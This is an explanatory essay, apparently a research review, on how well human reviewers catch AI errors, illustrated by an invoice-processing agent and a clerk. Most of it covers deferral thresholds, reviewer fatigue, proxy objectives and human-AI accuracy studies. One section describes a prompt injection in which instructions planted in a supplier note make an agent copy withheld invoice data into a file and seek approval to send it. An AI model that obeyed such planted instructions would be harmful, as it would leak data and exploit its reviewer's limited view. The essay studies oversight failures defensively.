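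Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and the researchers could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, and very few experiments went below 1%. The estimate is therefore more informative about the first agent than the second, and for both it comes from people searching images rather than comparing invoices with orders.

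If the clerk's catch rate did fall to 50% with the better agent, 20 errors would get through instead of 12. That is still a big improvement on 120, but the final error rate would have fallen only sixfold, while the agent's own error rate fell tenfold.

One possible remedy is to make errors temporarily more common. In some of Wolfe's experiments, short bursts with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets, and this continued when targets became rare again. The company could try the same by giving the clerk a batch of old invoices with planted errors each morning and telling her how she did. It would also have to count the good payments she stopped, because a reviewer who is more willing to report errors stops more of those.

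### Sending only the doubtful cases

The company could also send the clerk only the 1,000 entries to which the agent assigns the lowest confidence. If those contain 240 of the 400 errors, almost a quarter of the entries she sees are wrong. She catches 168 errors and stops 38 good entries, compared with 480 when she reads everything.

If someone redoes every stopped entry correctly, routing leaves 232 errors, compared with 120 after a full review. In the worst case, where the clerk spoils every good entry she stops, it leaves 270 instead of 600. Routing makes a harmful review useful without any change in her skill, because her pile now has about three good entries for every wrong one. Some breast-screening trials have used AI scores in a similar way to decide how much human reading a mammogram gets.

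The remaining choice is where to set the threshold. C. K. Chow worked on this problem in pattern recognition, in papers from 1957 and 1970, and his rule depends on costs. Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong. Write w_e for the cost of an error, w_c for the cost of a correct answer and w_r for the cost of handing the case over. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of p·w_e + (1 − p)·w_c, so handing it over is cheaper when

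**p > (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c)**

Suppose a review costs 4 euros of the clerk's time, a wrong payment costs the company 100 euros on average, and a correct one costs nothing extra. The company should then send her every entry with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. For payments where an error would cost 1,000 euros, the threshold drops to 0.4%. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that the threshold depends on these costs and has to change when they do. A company that copies a 95% confidence setting from a software manual implicitly accepts cost assumptions that may not match its own.

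The AI doesn't need the exact probability that an answer is right to decide whether to hand it over. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a handover is a fifth as bad as an error. The rule then accepts any answer with more than an 80% chance of being right, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to handing over a case, whatever the reviewer then does with it, but a handover is worth less when the reviewer makes mistakes. If the clerk catches only 70% of errors, the threshold in the 100-euro example rises from 4% to 5.7%. If she also stops 5% of good entries, at a cost of 20 euros each, it rises to about 7%. A less reliable reviewer should therefore receive fewer cases, though a manager might respond to missed errors by sending her more.

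A company sometimes can't put a price on a handover. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with two alternatives. A company can fix the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted answers and accept as many as possible, or fix the share it wants to accept and minimize the error rate. They prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts cases with an expected loss below a cut-off and rejects those above it. Fixing the share suits a company limited by how quickly its clerk can process the cases handed over, a situation described in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). If the clerk can review 60 entries a day, she should get the 60 with the highest expected loss.

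The reviewer removes the most errors in the first cases she is sent, because those are the most likely to be wrong. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections (here, cases sent to her) equals the threshold, the chance of error above which a case is sent. If the company has already sent her every case with more than a 4% chance of being wrong, the next hundred will contain about four errors, and later hundreds will contain fewer.

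#### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends only on how likely the AI is to be wrong, so it can send the clerk a case that she would get wrong too. In learning to defer, developers train a system to decide whether to answer a case itself or pass it to a particular person or group, based partly on how well that person or group handles such cases.

Suppose the agent is right on 80% of handwritten invoices and the clerk on 75%, while on foreign tax rules the agent is right 90% of the time and the clerk 99%. Chow's rule would send her the handwriting first, because the agent's confidence is lower there. A system that had learned to defer would send her the tax questions. The two approaches are closely related. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), for instance, connects its deferral rules to Chow's rule with the probabilities adjusted for the expert.

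To train such a system, the company needs a record of the clerk's answers on many cases where it also knows the correct answer. Her approvals alone are not enough, for the same reason that they make poor training data for the agent. Most methods also assume that she will keep performing as she did in the record, but her performance may change if she learns the tax rules better or has twice as many cases on a Friday.

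### When the AI is confidently wrong

In the routing example, 160 of the 400 errors never reached the clerk because the agent was confident about them. Even if she caught every error she saw, those 160 payments would still go out wrong. The overall catch rate is the share of errors that reach the reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. Here that is 60% times 70%, or 42%.

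Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that they cannot be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. The company could, for example, require more confidence for foreign invoices than for domestic ones. This helps with mistakes tied to a category the company already knows about.

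A confidence score is less help with unfamiliar cases than with ambiguous ones. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes between rejecting a case because it is ambiguous and rejecting it because the system had little or no similar training data. A smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8 is ambiguous, and the agent may well report low confidence. But if a new supplier prints its order number at the foot of the page and a delivery number at the top, where the agent expects the order number, the agent could read the delivery number perfectly, report 99% confidence, and make the same mistake on every invoice from that supplier.

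The company could use a separate detector to find invoices unlike those the agent has handled before, instead of relying on the agent's stated confidence. *Removable Defects*, citing earlier work by Cortes and colleagues, notes that when a system is limited in the answers it can learn, the best rule for handing over cases may not be any threshold on its own confidence. The paper also argues that detection takes few resources, since the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the reduction in misses. That result comes from a theorem about accumulating independent observations, and one invoice supplies a limited number of them. The company should still send the clerk a small random sample of the entries the agent is confident about, because otherwise it can't learn how many of them are wrong.

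### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

Two AI systems can make almost the same number of errors but differ in how well their confidence identifies those errors. Wang and colleagues cite an example from *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the data company Scale AI. Two systems of nearly equal accuracy needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability target.

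The study tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audit cases. Each system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It chose one of four verdicts and gave its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence was below a threshold, the case went to a human reviewer. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target as a safety margin, then tested it unchanged on the other half.

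On the first half, GPT-5.4 gave the correct verdict in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. The target for system and reviewer together was 76%, and a system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound was above it. The researchers calculated reliability as

(share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewer's success rate)

GPT-5.4 met the target with 39.2% of cases going to review, and Sonnet 5 met it with 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers more sharply. Based on the published figures, about 84% of the verdicts accepted without review were correct for Sonnet 5, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. The estimated reliability of the whole arrangement was also higher with Sonnet 5, at 85.6% compared with 82.8%.

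No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would get 90% of them right, whichever system sent them and however hard they were, though they point out that the cases sent to a person may be harder than average. To show how much depends on this assumption, they calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy would still qualify, which was about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. The assumption also means that no policy could exceed 90%. For a target of 85%, every system had to send over 90% of cases to review.

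Qwen-3.7-Plus needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax-M3 in only 33.9%, even though both were right in 66.4% of cases and Qwen's confidence was better at ranking its answers. A threshold can fall only between confidence values that a system uses, and the nearest one available for Qwen went well past the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five different values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. The gap of almost ten points between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 therefore partly reflects where the thresholds happened to fall. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

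Across the 16 systems in the paper, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well a system's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. A company choosing an invoice agent can't infer one from the other, so it should test both on its own invoices.

### A reviewer who tires

Chatrath and colleagues model a reviewer who gets 90% of cases right, however many she sees. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less accurate as the day goes on, and finds that sending her more cases can let more harm through.

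Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, deliberately including many hard ones. He classed 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model gave the less clear-cut actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and fixed rules scored the rest. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, while the others went to a simulated reviewer. Her reliability after ℓ reviews was

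r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews. After that her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% by the 45th and to the floor of 20% at the 65th. If all 125 actions go to her, she reviews the last 60 at 20% reliability.

Lowering the threshold for escalation lets fewer dangerous actions run automatically, but the reviewer is in a worse state by the time she reaches the later ones. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that got through, first at the best escalation rate and then with every action sent to her.

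| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewer fatigue changes the calculation behind Chow's rule. Before he added fatigue, Turan treated letting a blocked action run as 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, and the best policy was to escalate almost everything. That calculation weights each escalation equally. But when a reviewer tires, each extra escalation also makes her worse at judging later ones, so escalating a harmless command at ten in the morning can lead her to approve a dangerous one at four.

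Turan presents the result as a consequence of his assumptions. He didn't measure anyone's fatigue, and nobody knows whether real reviewers' performance declines in a straight line or where the decline begins. His simulated reviewer starts out perfect, so the true losses could be higher. The reviewer also never takes a break, which exaggerates the decline for people who do. So much danger gets through because the model applies a weak risk score to a difficult set of actions, and he asks readers to rely on the shape of the curve but not its level.

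His data also raise a problem for e, c and f, which all assume that an output is either wrong or acceptable. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious one called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was only moderate. If real reviewers differ as much, a reviewer's catch rate depends partly on whose labels the company treats as correct.

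Turan limits his argument to subjective judgments like these. Where the truth is eventually known, as in banking fraud, he would measure both the person and the machine against it and use the better one. That distinction seems too hasty in the invoice clerk's case. The purchase order gives her an objective amount to check the invoice against, but she can still be too tired to notice a difference.

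Adding reviewers can also prevent fatigue. In Turan's model, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could divide the 125 actions equally without tiring. They would then make no mistakes and catch every dangerous action. The best escalation rates in his table apply to one person working alone, and a company that can't accept 42% of the danger getting through could hire more people instead of raising the threshold.

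## What a reviewer cannot judge: the objective, the whole sequence and work too hard to check

Suppose the company hires enough clerks that none of them tires, and together they stop every wrong payment and no correct ones. The finance director has set the agent to pay each invoice on the sixtieth day, the last one the rules allow, because the money earns interest until then. A family firm that makes pallets for the warehouse has to borrow to pay its staff while it waits, and it eventually closes, even though the clerks checked every payment the company made to it and all of them were correct.

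The general argument has four steps:

1. A reviewer judges an output by comparing it with a reference standard.
2. The organisation derives that standard from the workflow's objective.
3. An output that serves the objective well therefore meets the standard, even if the objective is a bad one.
4. So a reviewer who applies the standard perfectly approves that output.

Better reviewing doesn't help, because the error rate and the catch rate count only outputs that fail the standard. A payment made on day sixty meets the standard, so it doesn't count as an error that a clerk could catch.

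A standard can also be a poor measure of a good objective. Suppose the director wants suppliers paid within thirty days, but the rule counts from the day somebody enters the invoice in the system. An invoice that sits in a tray for five weeks before it is entered then counts as new, so the clerk compares the payment date with the entry date and finds nothing wrong.

The argument is weakest where the standard doesn't come from the company's objective. The clerk judges the tone of a letter partly by her own sense of decency, and the law binds her whatever the director wants. The argument is strongest for accuracy checks, where she can check the answer against a document and her opinions don't matter.

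### Why a fixed objective is also useful

A new clerk can learn to match invoices in a morning and get through a few hundred a week because she doesn't have to decide what the company morally owes its suppliers. Another clerk, or an auditor checking later, would reach the same verdict.

If clerks released payments according to their own views of fairness, they would disagree, as Turan's simulated reviewers did, and a supplier's cash flow would depend on which clerk was working that day.

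Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that errors are easier to measure in AI built for a single task than in open-ended analysis by a general-purpose model. Developers of single-task AI decide what counts as a right answer when they define the task, so they can calculate an error rate and compare it between groups of people. Open-ended analysis often has no agreed standard, which makes its error rate hard to determine. Even for single-task AI, the error rate does not measure whether the developers chose the right objective.

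### Correcting errors and questioning goals

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, used a thermostat to explain the difference between single-loop and double-loop learning. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit turns the heat on or off to keep the room at that temperature. This is single-loop learning, because the device corrects errors under instructions that nobody questions. In double-loop learning, the thermostat would also question whether 68 is the right setting.

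He classed management information systems, quality control and even audits of quality control as single-loop. By his definition, single-loop work includes the clerk changing 4,180 to 1,480, the auditor checking her sample, and the developer retraining the agent to find order numbers at the foot of the page. Double-loop learning would start when somebody asked whether the company should keep a pallet maker waiting for sixty days.

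Argyris accepted single-loop learning where it was enough. He expected it to succeed when, for example, a company misses its budget and can fix the cause without questioning the budget's objectives or anyone's competence or loyalty. But he was concerned that organisations, often without realising it, suppress double-loop learning, which does question objectives.

Part of his explanation is the information managers get. They can't follow every case, so they set standards with tolerances and look only at what falls outside them. The figures they see are abstract and easy to compare, while people close to the work know concrete things that are hard to put in a table. The clerk may have heard the pallet maker's owner pleading on the phone, while the finance director sees that the company paid 99% of invoices within its terms. The director never hears about a payment made on day sixty, because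 it doesn't count as an exception.

Most of the people Argyris studied tried to keep control and avoid losing, and these habits made it hard for them to question the assumptions behind their own decisions. Subordinates who refuse to accept that an unjust result is necessary can seem disloyal, and some protect themselves by withholding or doctoring information.

Argyris describes a large newspaper whose top managers competed with one another. They believed a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry. A year after they introduced both, some errors had disappeared, but the new system hid the more difficult ones. This is a consultant's account of one client, so it can't show how often this happens. But it shows how a company could add checks, see its error count fall and become less likely to discuss what was wrong.

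### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, tools of this type assessed about 200 million people in the United States each year.

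The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict what the patient's care would cost the following year. The health system treated this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th, it gave the patient's doctor some background information and asked the doctor to consider whether the patient would benefit.

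Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital. The software would have passed an accuracy check comparing predicted costs with actual ones, and a check for racial bias in those predictions would have found very little. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

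The researchers found the fault when they compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. The researchers suggest several reasons, including obstacles to reaching care, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Because the health system spent less on equally sick Black patients, an accurate prediction of cost understated their need.

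To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes this as a well-known case of label bias, in which a system learns to predict a proxy instead of the outcome of interest. Cost was a reasonable proxy, since sicker people generally cost more, insurers already record costs, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The stated goal of finding people with complex health needs was also reasonable. The mistake was in how that goal was turned into a number, much like counting an invoice's age from the day somebody enters it.

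#### What the doctors changed

The health system asked the doctors who would benefit, which was a better basis for choosing patients than the software's prediction of who would be expensive. The researchers compared the patients who actually enrolled with groups of the same size chosen by other rules.

| How patients enter the programme | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, including doctors' decisions | 19.2% |
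| At random among patients with similar scores, at the actual enrolment rates | 18.3% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the correction, because chance could easily explain the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% (P = 0.83). Enrolment also depended on administrative factors that the simulations left out, such as which practice a patient attended, so the comparison doesn't isolate the doctors' judgment.

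A doctor might miss the problem because a score at the 60th percentile doesn't look like a mistake for a patient with five chronic conditions, unless the doctor knows of healthier patients elsewhere with the same score. The software also didn't refer patients below the 55th percentile to their doctors, just as the invoice clerk never sees the entries that the agent gets wrong with high confidence.

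The researchers also trained new versions of the software to predict different outcomes. The 3% of patients whom the cost version ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for a version that predicted chronic conditions. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group in the cost version and 26.7% in the chronic-conditions version. A reviewer who judged the versions by how accurately they predicted costs would therefore have preferred the one that excluded more sick Black patients.

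The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same type of data and training process but changed what the software predicted.

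### Harmful sequences of acceptable steps

A reviewer with a good objective and a good standard can still approve something harmful if she sees only one step of the sequence. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

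The user allows the agent to send files, has approved the auditor as a recipient and sees nothing odd in the file name. If she approves the request, the auditor receives the data she meant to withhold. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the proposed action to earlier ones. A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as sending the file to a prohibited recipient, from the request alone.

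The steps can also be days apart, with different people approving them, so a fraud can succeed even when everyone follows the procedure. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier sends a letter with a new phone number. On Monday the agent proposes the new number, and a clerk accepts it because the letter looks genuine. On Wednesday an invoice arrives with a new bank account, so a colleague calls the number on file, as the rule requires, and the fraudster answers. On Friday another clerk sees the note of the call and releases the payment.

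To detect such sequences, somebody has to keep a record of where things came from. In the system that Hossain and colleagues propose, each file carries the list of its sources. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

where L is the set of sources behind a file. The new file inherits every source of every input, whether or not the agent actually copied anything from it. This is cautious, but it isn't enough for the auditor's file, because permitted totals also come from raw rows. The system therefore also has to establish how the agent derived the file. If the record is incomplete, the system reports that it doesn't know, instead of treating the action as safe.

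Participants in their experiment approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see this history, so part of the problem is what the prompt leaves out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects to the bare question "allow this action?" because people can't see what authority they are lending. It compares them to a confused deputy, the security term for a program tricked into misusing its legitimate powers. Asking for consent once, before the work starts, doesn't solve this either. The user in the invoice example could have read the agent's whole plan beforehand, but the plan wouldn't have mentioned instructions the agent hadn't found yet.

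### Redo the work or trust it

Suppose the finance director asks the agent for a twelve-page analysis of which suppliers the company should drop, based on three years of invoices, delivery notes and emails. The clerk has to check it before it goes to the board. She can read it in twenty minutes, but she can't tell whether it is right without going through much of the same material.

Relins and Birks argue that human review is "conceptually incoherent" for the work some police forces want AI to do, such as summarising evidence and assessing risk. To find an error, the reviewer has to know the correct analysis already or work it out. They say the system's contribution is redundant if she already knows it, and that otherwise she has to repeat the work the system was supposed to save her. They contrast this with a risk score from a purpose-built tool, where the reviewer adds context that the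 tool lacks and doesn't need to check its workings.

A model's explanation of its answer doesn't make the answer much easier to check. Relins and Birks cite research showing that the reasons a model gives often don't reflect what determined its answer. A clerk who finds the agent's case against a supplier convincing therefore knows that it is well written, but not whether it reflects how the agent reached its conclusion.

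Their argument moves too quickly from being able to do a piece of work to having done it. An analyst who could write a case summary in four hours still benefits from a draft if she can check it in one. Let D be the time the work takes by hand, K the time it takes to check, and r the share of drafts that she then has to redo from scratch. Reviewing a draft saves her time if

K + rD < D, or **K/D < 1 − r**

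If one draft in ten needs redoing, she saves time on a four-hour summary whenever the check takes less than three hours and 36 minutes. The dilemma applies fully only when checking the work takes about as long as doing it.

For many tasks, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. In 1732 Leonhard Euler disproved Pierre de Fermat's belief that 4,294,967,297 is prime by showing that it equals 641 × 6,700,417. Anyone can confirm this with a pencil, though finding the factors took a great mathematician. Similarly, an agent in an accounts department might search 9,000 old orders for the one that matches a badly labelled invoice, and the clerk then has to compare only two documents.

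Reviewers find it harder to check that something is absent than that it is present. If the agent reports a credit of 120 euros on the second page of an invoice, the clerk can turn to that page. If it reports that three years of emails contain no complaints about a supplier, she has to search the emails. Relins and Birks point out that an analysis can mislead by omitting or overemphasising evidence even when every statement in it is true. An officer could check each sentence of a summary against the case file in an hour and still not know about a witness the summary left out.

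A check that is easy to run can also test too little. Relins and Birks cite work from 2025 in which AI-written code passed the automatic tests used as the reference standard but was often unfit for use.

Their claim therefore holds for long analyses whose value depends on completeness or balance, which are common in police work. It doesn't hold for human review in general, or even for every part of such an analysis. A company can make claims easy to check by asking the agent to cite a document for each one, and can have somebody redo one analysis in twenty from the original material to see what the others may be leaving out. Relins and Birks would go further and pause the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have suitable ways to evaluate them.

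### Refusing on ethical grounds

One reply to the argument about objectives is that a reviewer, unlike a thermostat, can act on her own sense of right and wrong. If the agent drafts a letter threatening to drop the pallet maker unless it accepts ninety-day terms, the clerk can refuse to send it because she thinks it is wrong.

The reviewer needs permission to reject an output that meets every rule, protection from punishment for doing so, and someone she can pass the objection to. She also needs to know whom the letter affects and how, which an approval screen may not tell her. Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

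How much a reviewer can change by refusing depends on who makes the decision. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* describes a doctor who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. An AI system prompts her to reconsider because of the diabetes, but she can choose between aims and answer that relieving acute pain matters more. In a contrasting example, a video recommendation system takes people's corrections into account but still optimizes its own objective function and decides what to show.

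The clerk's position is nearer to the second. She can stop the threatening letter, but she can't help the pallet maker by refusing a payment on day sixty, because the pallet maker would then wait longer. If she quietly applied her own ethics to every case, the company would lose the consistency that made her review useful. The company would do better to let her stop the letter and record an objection to the policy, which somebody with authority over the policy has to answer.

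### Learning from patterns of override

A pattern of objections and overrides can be a reason to change the objective. Suppose clerks rejected 40 letters last quarter, 31 of them to firms with fewer than ten employees. The finance director could treat these as 40 drafting errors and retrain the agent to write more gently, or could ask why the company is sending so many harsh letters to small firms.

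The second response requires someone to record the reasons for overrides and compare the rejected cases with the approved ones. That person must also be able to change the policy or raise the matter with someone who can. An analyst whose job is to reduce overrides will probably choose retraining.

This method works only if reviewers notice the problem in individual cases, and in the health example their decisions showed barely any pattern. The researchers found the fault because they had the software's inputs, predictions and objective, and separate records of patients' health. They note that such access is unusual because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary.

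With the right records, though, the test can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returned to the same case with a method for comparing possible targets. The method used a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the target that led to the least bias. But somebody had to think of chronic conditions as an alternative to cost before the method could compare them.

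### Setting bounds in advance

A person can also control a system by setting bounds beforehand, as the finance director did with the 200-euro limit. According to Baum and Laux, a reviewer judges whether a decision was acceptable, while someone setting bounds judges whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough. They say this differs from ordinary design because the person can return to the bounds and revise them for the particular use. For example, a driver who can't override emergency braking in time may be able to adjust its sensitivity.

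Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop the idea with an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, dozens of items an hour. She would lose most of the benefit of the agent if she approved each item, but if she only read a monthly summary, she would learn too late that it had sent unpublished results to a journalist.

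They propose that she write what they call a normative agenda, a set of rules, constraints and values, along with conditions for when the agent must refer a case to her. For example, she might forbid the agent from sharing unpublished work and require it to forward every press message to her. The agent acts within these limits. Afterwards, she reviews its logs and the reasons it gave, and revises the agenda.

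The agenda is meant to convey purposes that can't be seen in any single action. Baum and colleagues borrow the example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and yields correctly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A new employee would learn such priorities from colleagues and could ask about them. The leader can't rely on an agent to do either, so she has to write these priorities down.

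Bounds can prevent some of the harmful sequences that step-by-step approval misses. The company could set two rules that don't depend on a clerk remembering what happened on Monday. It could stop any file containing raw invoice rows from leaving its systems, however the agent created it, and could require a two-week wait between a change of phone number and a change of bank account.

Baum and colleagues say the approach can fail at four points: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The research leader might forget to mention grant applications, or the software might turn "unpublished work" into a filter that catches only files marked "draft". The agent might break a rule, or she might miss the breach in the logs. Baum and colleagues hold her answerable for the result even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions.

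That is reasonable only if she has the authority to change the rules and halt the agent, and has logs complete enough to show what it did. She still needs to review some cases as they arise, so the agenda includes conditions for referring them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping approval prompts for consequential actions, but treats the right number of prompts as an unsolved problem.

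Whether bounds can correct a bad objective depends on who sets them. The research leader chose her agent's purpose, so she can change it if she sees something she dislikes in the logs. In the accounts department, the finance director chose the purpose and would probably write the bounds too. An agent that pays on day sixty would stay within those bounds, so the logs would show no breach. To learn about the pallet maker, the director would need to talk to the clerk who answers the phone, or get information that the workflow doesn't collect, such as how long small suppliers wait and which have gone out of business.

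## Experiments on catching wrong answers

A clerk who checks payments can find that one of 4,180 euros should have been 1,480, but she can't learn from those checks whether the company treats its suppliers decently. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who work with AI. Fewer of them measure how often people notice the AI's wrong answers, and the rates vary widely.

### Better than the person, worse than the AI

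In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. In over 95% of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in an accuracy check.

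The tasks and scales varied, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did slightly worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

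People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). One research team had used the same design for several tasks, including two on which its AI was right 73% of the time. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers.

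Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Many reviewers may therefore lack this ability, because companies tend to buy AI for work that it does better than their staff. The suggestion also supports Bainbridge's doubts about asking operators to judge a machine that outperforms them, at least for tasks like the hotel reviews, where people had no document to check the answer against.

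Later work mostly agrees. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis showed no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked at generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person improved on the AI. Results were better on both measures when people and AI took different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

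These averages mix two things reviewers do, rejecting wrong answers and accepting right ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports the counts needed to separate them. In seven sets of clinical data, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The last two columns of the table show the catch rate and the false rejection rate calculated from those counts.

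| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors' final answers | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
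| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

On the knee scans, doctors corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but still scored below the AI, because they also changed a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, and it had four right answers for every wrong one. On the colorectal videos, doctors corrected only 42% of the errors but changed few right answers to wrong ones, and scored seven points above the AI. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The other two used real systems, for X-rays and colorectal lesions, and produced two of the three cases in which the final answers beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone.

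The doctors in these four failures lost accuracy mainly by trusting themselves too much. In Campagner and colleagues' counts for the knee scans, doctors kept a wrong diagnosis against the AI's right one 238 times, but abandoned a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 21 times. The other three failures follow the same pattern. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it.

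### Doctors and a failing AI

In other experiments, by contrast, wrong AI suggestions have led reviewers into error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often, so the results show how people respond to bad advice but can't predict how many cancers they would miss at work.

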